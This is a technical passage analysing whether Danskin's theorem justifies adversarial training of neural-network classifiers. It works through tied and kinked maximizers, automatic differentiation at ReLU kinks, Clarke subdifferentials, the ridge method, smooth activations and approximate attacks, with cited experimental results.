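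In *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, Cevher also shows runs that add back components that the theory doesn't cover. Each method has one run that meets the theoretical conditions and three with non-smooth activations: one with no other change, one with batch normalization and one with momentum. ReLU breaks the assumption that the loss is differentiable in θ. Batch normalization makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the inner maximization no longer splits into a separate problem for each image. Momentum adds part of the previous steps to the current one, so the update doesn't exactly follow the direction DDi computes.

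The advantage did not carry over to commonly used networks. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that PGD training of networks with ReLU and batch normalization still performs better, and that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, a co-author, tells his students that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter".

The early gain on smooth networks is also weak evidence that ties slowed PGD training. An epoch of DDi takes about M times as many gradient computations as an epoch of PGD training with the same attack, so comparing progress per epoch favours DDi. Ties should also matter most late in training, when the average gradient is small relative to the differences between gradients at different maximizers.

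### DDi on text

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tests DDi on language models trained to classify text, for example to decide whether a movie review is positive or negative. Searching for altered sentences is slow, so the attack used during training perturbs the vectors that represent the words. The attacks used for testing change the text itself, for example by replacing words with synonyms.

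Most of DDi's large early apparent gain came from step 4, which divides the gradient by its length. This normalization made the classifier extremely overconfident. On unaltered reviews, its average confidence in its own answers was 99.97%, compared with about 97% without normalization. On attacked reviews, the figures were 99.9% and 86%. When every probability is close to 0 or 1, small changes to the text barely affect the output, so the attack has little to guide its search.

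An attacker can get around this by calibrating a copy of the classifier, which means dividing its class scores by a positive constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy. The division does not change which class scores highest. The attacker then searches for adversarial examples on the copy and uses them against the original.

The table gives accuracy on movie reviews under one word-replacement attack, in percent. All the networks used normalized gradients during training.

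| Training method | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 64.5 | 25.2 |
| DDi, 3 examples, 3 steps | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| DDi, 3 examples, 5 steps | 55.5 | 31.1 |
| DDi, 3 examples, 7 steps | 40.1 | 31.2 |
| DDi, 5 examples, 5 steps | 50.6 | 28.1 |
| DDi, 5 examples, 7 steps | 31.7 | 29.9 |

With three attack steps, DDi's accuracy falls from 61.1% to 23.1% after calibration, close to the result for ordinary training. With five steps, the number used in PGD training, DDi is about six points more accurate than PGD. That may be a real advantage, although the reported margin for this DDi result is ±4.6 points.

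Varying the number of adversarial examples tests more directly whether ties matter. If missed maximizers were the main problem, using five examples instead of three should help. After calibration, accuracy with five examples is 3.0 points lower at five attack steps and 1.3 points lower at seven. These differences are about as large as the reported margins, so the results show no benefit from additional maximizers but do not rule one out.

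### How much does an exact tie matter?

If the loss meets the conditions of Danskin's theorem, then for almost every θ, the gradient at any exact maximizer equals ∇φ(θ), so the corollary holds. It can fail only at a θ where two maximizers have different gradients, and the set of such θ has measure zero.

Even then, a tie can create a kink in φ only if a change in θ can break it. Suppose a network always gives the same output for an image and its mirror image. If an input image is symmetric, the mirror image of any maximizing perturbation is also a maximizer. The two perturbations have the same loss for every θ, so their gradients are equal and the tie is harmless.

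Kinks can still matter, because training steps have finite length and can cross them. Suppose the linear classifier starts at w = (1, 0.01) instead of (1, 0). The worst perturbation is now unique, (−1, −1), and the negative gradient there is a descent direction. Following it reduces the second weight, which reaches zero at a learning rate of about 0.03. At larger learning rates, the second weight becomes negative, the worst perturbation switches to (−1, 1), and the robust loss starts to rise. Any learning rate above about 0.07 leaves the loss higher than before the step. At 0.5, it rises from 0.477 to 0.525, almost the same outcome as at the exact tie.

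The longest step that lowers the loss shrinks in proportion to the distance from the tie. If the second weight starts at 0.001, a step lowers the loss only if the learning rate is below about 0.007. So no fixed learning rate is small enough at every θ, even if training never reaches an exact tie.

Minimization can also lead toward ties. In this example, the second feature is 0.1 and the adversary can change it by 1, so any nonzero weight on it increases the robust loss. The best second weight is therefore zero, where the maximizers tie. Balcan and colleagues found that the equilibrium classifier in their game also gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. A robust loss often has its minimum at a kink because training lowers the largest loss until another perturbation produces an equally large one.

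Something similar may happen in neural networks. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST networks used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. This is at most suggestive, because zero weights in a deep network do not prove that maximizers tie.

Averaging over many examples makes failure less likely. Suppose the trainer uses the gradient v̄ᵢ on example i, and let v̄ now be the average of these gradients over the training set. By Danskin's formula, the robust risk changes along −v̄ at the rate

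ρ′(θ; −v̄) = −‖v̄‖² + the average over i of max over maximizers δ of v̄ · (v̄ᵢ − ∇θgᵢ(θ, δ))

Here gᵢ is the loss on example i, and each maximum is over that example's maximizers. An example with only one maximizer contributes zero to the average, and an example with tied maximizers contributes zero or more. The robust risk rises at first only if the combined contribution of the tied examples exceeds ‖v̄‖².

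If one example in a thousand has a tie, and the gradients at its maximizers differ by a vector of length d, its contribution is at most ‖v̄‖d/1000, where v̄ is the average gradient. The step can then fail only if d is at least 1,000 times ‖v̄‖. Failure is unlikely early in training, when the gradients of different examples largely agree, but becomes more likely near a minimum, where they largely cancel and v̄ is short.

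### Evidence from PGD

Cevher argues that maximizers are typically not unique. In *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, he shows the results of running an attack on the same image from different starting points. The perturbations are clearly separated, but their losses cluster around a value well above the loss on the unaltered image.

Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2017, when they found that PGD reached widely separated local maxima with similar losses. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Along the straight line between pairs of them, the loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, though still considerably higher than at a random point in the box. The maxima were therefore separate peaks, unlike the maximizers of the linear classifier, which lie on a line where the loss is constant.

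The two sets of measurements show that near-ties are common, and a near-tie can make a training step of ordinary length fail. Neither set establishes an exact tie. If two peaks have losses of 1.000 and 0.999, only the first can be the global maximum, and the derivative given by Danskin's theorem does not depend on the second. Equal values in an experiment would not prove a tie either, because PGD stops near a peak without reaching it exactly.

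Suppose the loss at the highest peak has gradient v₁ with respect to θ, and the loss at the next peak is lower by Δ and has gradient v₂. A step of −ηv₁ changes the loss at the second peak by about −η v₁ · v₂. If this change is larger than Δ, the second peak ends up higher than the first was before the step, so the robust loss rises. With η = 0.1 and v₁ · v₂ = −0.5, this happens for any gap below about 0.05. If v₁ · v₂ is positive, a short enough step lowers both peaks, however small the gap.

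The sign of v₁ · v₂ therefore matters as much as the gap. It depends on gradients with respect to the network's parameters, but the reported distances and angles are between perturbations of the image. The loss can have the same gradient with respect to θ at widely separated perturbations, as θδ² does at its maximizers −1 and 1.

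## What changes when the network uses ReLU and max-pooling?

ReLU, the activation max(0, u), has slope 0 for negative inputs, slope 1 for positive inputs and no derivative at 0. A max-pooling unit, which outputs the largest of a small group of values, has a similar kink wherever the two largest values tie, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) for two values. Danskin's theorem requires the loss g to be continuously differentiable in θ, and with either component it no longer is. For example, a single unit ReLU(wx + b) has a kink in w and b wherever wx + b = 0.

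Part of the theorem still holds. The robust loss φ remains locally Lipschitz, so it has a gradient at almost every θ. But the gradient of g at the maximizer may not exist, or may differ from the gradient of φ.

### Do kinks matter if they have measure zero?

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged the problem but argued that the discontinuities of the gradient form a set of measure zero, so in practice "we will never encounter the problematic points". A set of measure zero has no volume, like a line drawn in a square. A point chosen uniformly at random from the square has probability zero of being on the line.

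The argument holds for a pair (θ, δ) drawn at random from a continuous distribution. But an attack searches for the δ that maximizes the loss, and that point can lie on a kink, just as the highest points of a roof lie on its ridge.

The structure of ReLU networks makes it likely that the worst perturbation δ puts some units at their kinks, where their input is zero. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) uses the fact that such a network is linear on a polyhedron around each input, made up of the inputs that switch the same units on and off. The class scores are therefore linear in δ on each polyhedron, so cross-entropy is convex in δ there. These polyhedra divide the box of allowed perturbations into bounded pieces, and a convex function on a bounded polyhedron reaches its maximum at a corner. For a CIFAR-10 image, at least 3,072 constraints hold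 exactly at each corner of a piece, and each constraint puts either a pixel value at its limit or a unit at its kink. So some maximizer is a corner of the box or lies on a kink. If that maximizer leaves ten pixel values strictly inside their limits, at least ten units are at their kinks.

How often maximizers lie on kinks in trained networks is unclear, and there appears to be no published count. The closest measurements concern training in general. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) varied the number that software uses as the slope of ReLU at 0, which matters only if some unit receives an input of exactly 0. In 32-bit precision, changing this number altered the computed gradients considerably about half of the time. Because computers round numbers, they land on kinks that a random real number would miss, even without an adversary.

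However, *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that a deep ReLU network with random weights is very likely to be almost linear in a fairly large ball around an input. If the loss rises almost linearly across the box, its maximizer is probably at or near a corner, and its kinks there are slight. But training changes the weights, so the result may not hold for a trained network.

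### A maximizer that stays on a kink

The following loss shows what can go wrong:

g(θ, δ) = 0.5θ − |δ − θ|, with δ between −1 and 1

For every θ between −1 and 1, the only maximizer is δ = θ, which removes the penalty |δ − θ|. The robust loss is therefore φ(θ) = 0.5θ, with slope 0.5. The kinks form the line δ = θ, which has no area in the plane, but all of these maximizers lie on it. No maximizers are tied here, so this failure is separate from the one that disproves Corollary A.2.

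A small ReLU network can produce this loss, up to a smooth increasing transformation. Two hidden units compute ReLU(δ − θ) and ReLU(θ − δ), and the network outputs 0.5θ minus their sum. If we treat the output as the score of the wrong label and apply the logistic loss, the maximizer stays the same and every slope is multiplied by the same positive number.

The loss is 1.5θ − δ when δ is just above the maximizer θ and −0.5θ + δ when δ is just below it, so its slope in θ is 1.5 above and −0.5 below. A perturbation slightly below θ therefore gives a gradient with the wrong sign, however close it is to the maximizer. If the loss were continuously differentiable, a perturbation close enough to the only maximizer would give nearly the right gradient.

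PGD can easily end on the wrong side. Suppose θ = 0.3 and the attack takes seven sign steps of size 0.25 from δ = 0. It alternates between 0.25 and 0.5, ending at 0.25. The trainer computes a slope of −0.5 there and, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises θ to 0.35. With δ fixed at 0.25, the loss falls from 0.10 to 0.075, but the robust loss rises from 0.15 to 0.175. Shorter attack steps would bring δ closer to 0.3 without changing either slope.

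With a random start, this attack ends below θ half of the time and above it the other half. The average slope is then 0.5, which is correct, so the errors might cancel over many training steps. This relies on the roof being equally steep on both sides. Suppose the penalty is three times as steep on the left:

g(θ, δ) = 0.5θ − 3(θ − δ) if δ < θ, and 0.5θ − (δ − θ) if δ ≥ θ

The robust loss is still 0.5θ, but the slopes in θ are now −2.5 on the left and 1.5 on the right. Sign steps don't depend on steepness, so the attack still ends on each side half the time. The average slope is −0.5, so training moves θ the wrong way on average.

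### What software returns at the kink

Even an attack that lands exactly on the kink may not help. Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, stress that the result depends on the program and not only on the function it computes. In their experiment, TensorFlow gave ReLU(t) a slope of 0 at t = 0. It gave a slope of 1 there for ReLU(−t) + t, which equals ReLU(t) for every t, and 1/2 for the average of the two expressions, which also equals ReLU(t).

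The absolute value in the first example has the same ambiguity. The table shows three correct ways to compute |u|, where u = δ − θ, and the slope that automatic differentiation returns for each at u = 0 if it takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0.

| Formula for the absolute value | Its slope in u at 0 | Slope of g in θ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 ReLU(u) − u | −1 | −0.5 |
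| 2 ReLU(−u) + u | 1 | 1.5 |

Only the first formula gives the slope of the robust loss, and it does so because the two halves of the roof happen to be symmetric.

### Clarke's extension of the theorem

Frank Clarke generalized the gradient to locally Lipschitz functions, which can have kinks. The Clarke subdifferential of such a function f at θ, written ∂ᶜf(θ), is the convex hull of all limits of gradients ∇f(θₙ) as points θₙ where f is differentiable approach θ. For a convex function, it equals the ordinary subdifferential, so for |θ| at 0 it is again the interval [−1, 1].

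The function −|θ| also has the subdifferential [−1, 1] at 0, but it has a peak there instead of a valley. Clarke regularity distinguishes the two cases. A function is regular at θ if, in every direction h, its directional derivative equals the largest inner product of h with a vector in ∂ᶜf(θ). At 0, this largest inner product is 1 for both functions when h = ±1. The directional derivative is 1 for |θ|, which is regular there, and −1 for −|θ|, which is not. Smooth functions and convex functions are regular. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) points out that −ReLU is not regular at 0, so most optimization theories exclude even the simplest ReLU networks.

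In 1975, Clarke extended Danskin's result to Lipschitz losses:

∂ᶜφ(θ) is contained in the convex hull of the sets ∂ᶜθ g(θ, δ) over all maximizers δ

Here ∂ᶜθ is the subdifferential in θ with δ held fixed. The two sides are equal if g is regular in θ. (The formula also needs a condition that replaces joint continuity of the gradient, namely that limits of subgradients at nearby pairs (θ′, δ′) belong to the subdifferential at (θ, δ). The function θ²δ/(θ² + δ²), used earlier to show why Danskin's theorem needs joint continuity, violates it.)

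The symmetric example meets this condition but isn't regular, because for fixed δ the loss has a roof-shaped kink in θ. For every θ between −1 and 1, the right side of the formula is the interval [−0.5, 1.5], whereas the left side contains only 0.5. The formula is correct, but a trainer who picks a number from the interval may get the wrong sign. *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems* (Pauwels, 2021) gives a similar example, −|θ − δ|, where for every θ the robust loss is 0 but the formula gives [−1, 1].

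Only a roof-shaped kink causes this trouble. With δ fixed at the maximizer, g lies on or below φ and touches it at the current θ. If φ has a gradient there, g can have the same gradient or a roof-shaped kink, but not a valley-shaped one.

### Conservative gradients

Another practical drawback of Clarke's subdifferential is that automatic differentiation may not return one of its elements. For instance, [ReLU(−t) + t] − ReLU(t) is always 0, but TensorFlow computes its derivative at t = 0 as 1. Bolte and Pauwels therefore proposed a looser notion of derivative in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019).

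A conservative gradient of f assigns to each θ a set D(θ) of vectors from which we can recover f by integration. Take any path γ(t), with t from 0 to 1, and choose any vector v(t) from D(γ(t)) at each time. Then

f(γ(1)) − f(γ(0)) = ∫ γ′(t) · v(t) dt

(The path must be absolutely continuous and the choice measurable. D(θ) must be nonempty and locally bounded, and it must contain the limits of its vectors at nearby points.)

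With one parameter, this definition allows wrong slopes at isolated points. A path either passes through such a point in an instant or stops there with zero velocity, so the slope there contributes nothing to the integral. For ReLU, D(0) may therefore contain all three slopes that TensorFlow returned.

The sets in Clarke's formula do not form a conservative gradient of φ, because a conservative gradient cannot contain wrong slopes throughout an interval. In the symmetric example, the robust loss rises by 0.25 as θ moves from 0 to 0.5, but integrating slopes chosen from [−0.5, 1.5] along the way can give anything from −0.25 to 0.75.

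Bolte and Pauwels (2020) made the measure-zero argument rigorous for ordinary training. They proved that automatic differentiation returns the true gradient except on a set of measure zero, for a class of functions that includes most machine-learning losses. They also studied artificial critical points, where the computed gradient is zero although the function has a nonzero slope. For example, subtracting TensorFlow's version of the zero function above from t still gives t, but the computed slope at t = 0 is 0, so a gradient method that started there would never move. Bolte and Pauwels proved that mini-batch gradient descent avoids such points with probability one if it starts at random.

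That theorem assumes exact real arithmetic rather than the floating-point arithmetic computers use. It also applies to the parameters, which start at random, but not to the maximizer, which the attack selects.

### The ridge method

Pauwels proved that a different choice of gradient does work at a kinked maximizer. The ridge method repeats three steps.

1. Find an exact global maximizer δ for the current θ.
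2. Find a vector u such that (u, 0) belongs to the Clarke subdifferential of g in θ and δ jointly.
3. Replace θ by θ − ηu, where the step size η shrinks over time.

The joint subdifferential is taken over θ and δ together, so each of its elements has a part for θ and a part for δ. In the symmetric example, the gradient is (−0.5, 1) on the left of the kink and (1.5, −1) on the right. The δ parts cancel only if we weight the two gradients equally, which gives (0.5, 0). So u = 0.5, which is the slope of the robust loss.

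The weights matter in the steeper example, where the gradients are (−2.5, 3) and (1.5, −1). Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 cancel the δ components and again give (0.5, 0), whereas equal weights gave the wrong sign. If g is smooth and the maximizer lies inside the perturbation set, the gradient in δ is already zero, so u is the usual gradient ∇θg.

Pauwels's theorem assumes that g is locally Lipschitz and definable. Definable functions do not oscillate infinitely often or behave like fractals. The simplest ones, such as ReLU, have graphs that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe. Larger classes of definable functions also include functions such as the exponential, which cross-entropy uses. According to Bareilles and colleagues, nearly every function that appears in deep learning is definable. When g meets both conditions, the vectors u from all maximizers, together with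 their weighted averages, form a conservative gradient of φ.

If the step sizes tend to zero but their sum is infinite, and θ stays bounded, the robust loss converges. At every limit point of θ, some weighted average of the vectors u at the maximizers is zero. Every local minimum of φ satisfies this condition, but other points may too. This result does not give a rate of convergence.

Some assumption like definability is necessary. Pauwels used a fractal set to construct a loss whose maximum over δ equals θ for θ between 0 and 1. The robust loss has slope 1 there, but the ridge method can use u = 0 at every θ in the interval and so remain at the same point.

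The theorem also places no limits on δ, whereas an adversary must stay inside a box. We can remove this mismatch by extending the loss to a function g that is also defined outside the box. There, g equals the loss at the nearest allowed perturbation minus the distance to that perturbation. The maximum and the maximizers stay the same, and g is still Lipschitz and definable.

Standard adversarial training does not carry out the ridge method. PGD is not guaranteed to find an exact maximizer, and *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding one in a box is NP-hard for some ReLU networks. Training also omits the second step. It computes one gradient at the perturbation where the attack stopped and discards the δ component, which could have shown that the result is not admissible. After the seven-step attack above, the full gradient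 is (−0.5, 1). The δ component is 1, so the loss still rises as δ increases, and −0.5 is not an admissible u.

In these one-dimensional examples, a modified attack would come closer to the correct slope. If the attack on the steeper loss followed the gradient itself instead of its sign, its steps on the left of the kink would be three times as long as those on the right, so near the kink it would take a quarter of its steps on the left and three quarters on the right. The average of the θ-gradients over those steps would then be about 0.5, the correct value, but standard training uses only the last step.

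### Smooth activations

A simpler remedy is to remove the kinks. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, replaced ReLU with smooth functions, among them parametric softplus:

f(u) = (1/a) ln(1 + e^(au)), with slope 1/(1 + e^(−au))

With a = 10, the slope rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as u crosses 0. With this change in the symmetric example, the maximizer is still δ = θ and the robust loss still has slope 0.5, but g now meets the conditions of Danskin's theorem. The slope of g in θ has the right sign when δ is less than about 0.11 below θ. At δ = θ − 0.05, for example, it is about 0.26 instead of −0.5.

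Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a single-step attack and ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale. They first kept ReLU in the network and used the slope of softplus only when computing gradients. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Where softplus slopes replaced ReLU slopes | Unaltered images | 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
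| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| In the attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| In the parameter update | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| In both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

The third row is the most relevant to Danskin's theorem, because the attack computes gradients the same way and only the gradient in θ differs. Robust accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the training loss fell from 2.71 to 2.59. In ordinary training, the same replacement raised accuracy only from 76.8% to 77.0%. Kinks therefore seem to do more harm in adversarial training.

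Using softplus in the network itself raised robust accuracy further, to 38.7%. SiLU, which multiplies u by 1/(1 + e^(−u)), was the best smooth activation, with 42.3% robust accuracy and 69.7% accuracy on unaltered images. A larger network, EfficientNet-L1, reached 58.6% under attack and 82.2% on unaltered images, 11.6 and 9.5 points above the previous best defence.

Doubling the computation in other ways improved robust accuracy less. A two-step attack with ReLU raised it by 0.6 points, but training for twice as many epochs lowered it by 1.8 points.

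These experiments don't establish that maximizers at kinks were the cause. The training attack took a single step of size ε, so it would often have stopped far from any maximizer. Softplus and SiLU are both smooth, but their results differ by 3.6 points, so other features of an activation must matter too.

Smoothing also has a drawback that worsens as the activation approaches ReLU. In *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, Katende (2025) considers one unit with a squared loss, ½(ReLU(wx + b) − y)². As wx + b crosses 0, the gradient jumps from zero to a vector of length |y|√(x² + 1), however small the change in w and b. Katende proves that as smooth activations converge to ReLU, the maximum rate of change of this loss's gradient grows without limit. In the symmetric example, raising a from 10 to 100 brings softplus closer to ReLU but reduces the tolerable error in δ from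 0.11 to 0.011.

Theorists use smoothing too. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyzes a network whose activation is 0 for negative inputs, follows a cubic curve up to a small threshold, and is linear beyond it, so its conclusions are about a network without ReLU's kink at zero.

### Kinks and the speed of training

Training steps can also cross kinks in θ without landing on them, as they did for the two-feature linear classifier. Katende states without proof that typical training paths of ReLU networks cannot avoid such crossings.

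*GD doesn't make the cut* (Kumar, 2024) also disputes the common view that kinks are harmless because training rarely lands on them. It cites a finding by Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht that local minima of ReLU networks are generically nondifferentiable. Minimizing over θ leads to kinks at the bottom of valleys, just as maximizing over δ leads to kinks along ridges in the roof argument.

Kumar compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation of similar shape, in ordinary training of image classifiers. Without batch normalization, the GELU networks converged faster, especially the deeper ones. With batch normalization, the difference disappeared. A softplus network with a = 1,000, though also smooth, converged more slowly than the ReLU network, so smoothness alone did not determine the speed of convergence. Kumar could not explain this result. He also notes that most recent language and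 image models use transformers with GELU, so they don't have ReLU's kink.

Bertoin and colleagues found that batch normalization reduces the influence of the slope assigned to ReLU at 0, and that a slope of 0 was the most efficient choice for plain stochastic gradient descent. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, extended the question to max-pooling, where software needs a rule for sharing the gradient among tied values. Test accuracy stayed stable under rules that produced small derivatives, but rules that produced large ones could make training unstable. These results may help explain why adversarial training works with ReLU and batch normalization, but none of the experiments used perturbed images.

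Even with smooth activations, the robust loss can have kinks, because the worst perturbation may jump from one part of the allowed set to another as θ changes. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) both bound how much the gradient of the robust loss can differ between two nearby values of θ. Because of these possible jumps, the bounds include a term that does not vanish as the two values approach each other. Zhong and colleagues show that this term can be especially large when the adversary may change only a few pixels but by any amount, since two such perturbations can lie very far apart. They therefore smooth the training objective instead of the activation. They use soft labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes, and a loss that balances robustness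 against accuracy on unaltered images.

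## What if the inner maximum is found only approximately?

The gradient at an approximate maximizer can point the wrong way, even when the loss there is very close to the maximum. The roof-shaped examples showed that kinks can cause the same error, so from here on we assume that g has continuous first derivatives in θ and δ.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD finds only approximate maximizers. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* says that Danskin's theorem therefore does not strictly apply, though adversarial training seems to work anyway. Liang and colleagues warn that a substantially suboptimal perturbation can misdirect the parameter update. Attacks during training usually take ten steps or fewer, and Liang and colleagues also found that even the longer attacks used for testing often stop too early. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, the default iteration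 limit of AutoAttack's APGD was generally too low, and a limit of 500 may still have been too low for some images.

### A small gap in loss

Let δ̄ be the perturbation that the attack returns, and let Δ = φ(θ) − g(θ, δ̄) be the gap between the maximum loss and the loss at δ̄. Take g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0.001 the only maximizer is δ = 1, where the loss is 0.001 and the gradient in θ is 1. If the attack returns δ̄ = −1, the loss there is −0.001, so Δ is only 0.002, but the gradient is −1, which has the wrong sign. A step of length 0.0005 against the correct gradient lowers the robust loss to 0.0005. The same step against the gradient at δ̄ raises it to 0.0015.

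Running the attack to a fixed tolerance does not remove the problem. If the attack may fall short of the maximum by Δ, then at every nonzero θ between −Δ and Δ it may return a perturbation whose gradient has the wrong sign. With exact maximizers, the gradient can be wrong only at the tie, θ = 0, so Corollary A.2 holds for almost every θ. This result does not extend to approximate maximizers.

At a fixed θ with a single maximizer, the error in the gradient tends to zero as the gap does. This is because the set S is compact, so perturbations whose losses approach the maximum must approach the maximizer, and the gradient is continuous. But the gap required for a given accuracy depends on θ. In the example, the error is Δ/|θ|, so an error of 0.01 requires a gap of 0.005 at θ = 0.5 and 0.00001 at θ = 0.001.

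### The argument from a smaller perturbation set

Mądry and colleagues defended adversarial training even when PGD stops at a local maximum. They chose a subset S′ of S on which the local maximum is the global one, and applied Danskin's theorem to S′ instead of S. The gradient then gives a descent direction for the worst loss over S′. They argued that if the local maximum is a true adversarial example, a training step lowers the loss there and so makes progress toward a robust model.

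The first part is correct if δ̄ is the only maximizer in S′. But the maximum over S′ is only a lower bound on φ, because S′ leaves out some perturbations in S. In the earlier example, (θ − δ)² on [−1, 1], the loss at θ = 0.5 has a local maximum of 0.25 at δ = 1 and its global maximum of 2.25 at δ = −1. If the attack climbs to δ = 1, we can take S′ to be the interval from 0.5 to 1. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is −1, so a descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves θ to 0.6. The maximum over S′ falls from 0.25 to 0.16, while the robust loss rises from 2.25 to 2.56.

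S′ also depends on θ, so successive steps may lower the maxima of different functions. Suppose the attack always starts at δ = 0.8 and climbs to the nearest peak. When θ is below 0.8, the attack ends at δ = 1 and training raises θ. Once θ passes 0.8, the attack ends at δ = −1 and training lowers θ. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ keeps moving between about 0.46 and 0.84. Every step lowers the maximum over the current S′, but the robust loss stays between about 2.1 and 3.4, above its minimum of 1.

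Random starting points solve the problem in this example. The attack then ends at −1 with probability (1 + θ)/2 and at 1 with probability (1 − θ)/2, so the average gradient is 4θ, which always has the right sign. This works because more starting points lead to the higher peak than to the lower one, but in a network, few starting points may reach the higher peak.

The argument would also justify training on any perturbation, because it doesn't limit how small S′ can be. If S′ contains only δ̄, then δ̄ is its global maximizer, whatever δ̄ is. With S′ = {0}, the same reasoning would justify ordinary training, which lowers the loss on the unaltered image. The argument needs some reason to think that the loss at δ̄ stays close to the robust loss as θ changes.

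### Training on one-step examples

In one case from Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the two losses diverged almost completely. They trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with ε = 8. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Training examples | Unaltered images | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
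| Fast gradient sign | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Under PGD, the network trained on one-step examples did slightly worse than the network with no adversarial training. PGD examples made against a separately trained copy also reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, so the weakness was not specific to one initialization. A narrower network trained on one-step examples behaved the same way, with 90.9% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0.0% under PGD.

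The wide network was also more accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, which Mądry and colleagues attribute to label leaking. The one-step attack produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can overfit to them. Because the attack uses the true label to compute its gradient, the perturbation can carry information about the label, and the network learns to use that information.

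Here training lowered the loss at the perturbation the attack returned, as expected from the argument from S′. But a misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the robust loss remained at or above that value on nearly every test image. Mądry and colleagues found that at smaller ε the loss is often close to linear within the box. One step then ends near the perturbations that PGD finds, which makes the one-step attack reasonable to train against.

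### Losses that are strongly concave in the perturbation

A small gap does guarantee a small gradient error if the loss curves downward fast enough in δ. For μ > 0, g is μ-strongly concave in δ if, for all δ₁ and δ₂ in a convex set S,

g(θ, δ₂) ≤ g(θ, δ₁) + ∇δg(θ, δ₁) · (δ₂ − δ₁) − (μ/2)‖δ₂ − δ₁‖²

Such a loss has a single maximizer δ*. No allowed move away from δ* raises the loss to first order, so ∇δg(θ, δ*) · (δ̄ − δ*) ≤ 0. Setting δ₁ = δ* and δ₂ = δ̄ in the definition therefore gives

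Δ ≥ (μ/2)‖δ̄ − δ*‖², or ‖δ̄ − δ*‖ ≤ √(2Δ/μ)

If the gradient in θ changes by at most L for each unit of distance in δ, it follows that

‖∇θg(θ, δ̄) − ∇φ(θ)‖ ≤ L√(2Δ/μ)

If this bound is smaller than ‖∇φ(θ)‖, the negative of the computed gradient is a descent direction of φ, because the error is too small to rotate the gradient by 90° or more.

The earlier example θδ − δ²/2 has μ = L = 1. At θ = 0.6, the maximizer is δ = 0.6. If the attack stops at δ = 0.5, the gap is 0.005 and the bound is 0.1, which equals the error in the gradient. The bound depends on the square root of the gap, so reducing the error tenfold requires a gap one hundredth as large. The bound does not apply to the loss θδ, which has no curvature in δ and therefore no positive μ.

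A network's loss is not generally strongly concave in δ. A strongly concave loss has one local maximum, but PGD finds many that are far apart. Even for a linear classifier, the logistic loss is convex in δ.

### Losses that are convex in the parameters

A weaker guarantee holds if g is convex in θ. Let v̄ = ∇θg(θ, δ̄). Repeating the short proof of the convex version of Danskin's theorem with an approximate maximizer gives, for every θ′,

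φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ̄) ≥ g(θ, δ̄) + v̄ · (θ′ − θ) = φ(θ) − Δ + v̄ · (θ′ − θ)

So the linear function that has slope v̄ and the value φ(θ) − Δ at θ never rises above φ. In convex optimization, v̄ is called an ε-subgradient of φ at θ, where ε is the shortfall Δ, not the radius of the box.

Suppose that φ has a minimizer θ°. Substituting it for θ′ gives

v̄ · (θ − θ°) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ°) − Δ

If the robust loss exceeds its minimum by more than Δ, the right side is positive, and a short enough step along −v̄ brings θ closer to θ°. The step may still raise the robust loss, as a step against an exact subgradient can. In the example with θδ at θ = 0.001, the robust loss is 0.001 above its minimum and the gap is 0.002, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that the step brings θ closer to the minimizer, and the step in fact moves θ away from it.

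For convex problems, an attack with a small gap can mislead training in this way only when the robust loss is near its minimum. This result doesn't cover neural networks, where approximation is unavoidable, because their losses are not convex in θ. It does cover linear classifiers, but when perturbations are confined to a box, the worst one has an exact formula, so approximation is unnecessary.

### Measuring the attack's progress

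A trainer cannot compute Δ without knowing the maximum. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a quantity that the trainer can compute, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

c(δ̄) = max over δ in S of (δ − δ̄) · ∇δg(θ, δ̄)

This is the largest increase in loss that a linear approximation at δ̄ predicts anywhere in S. For the box of radius ε it equals

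c(δ̄) = ε‖∇δg(θ, δ̄)‖₁ − δ̄ · ∇δg(θ, δ̄)

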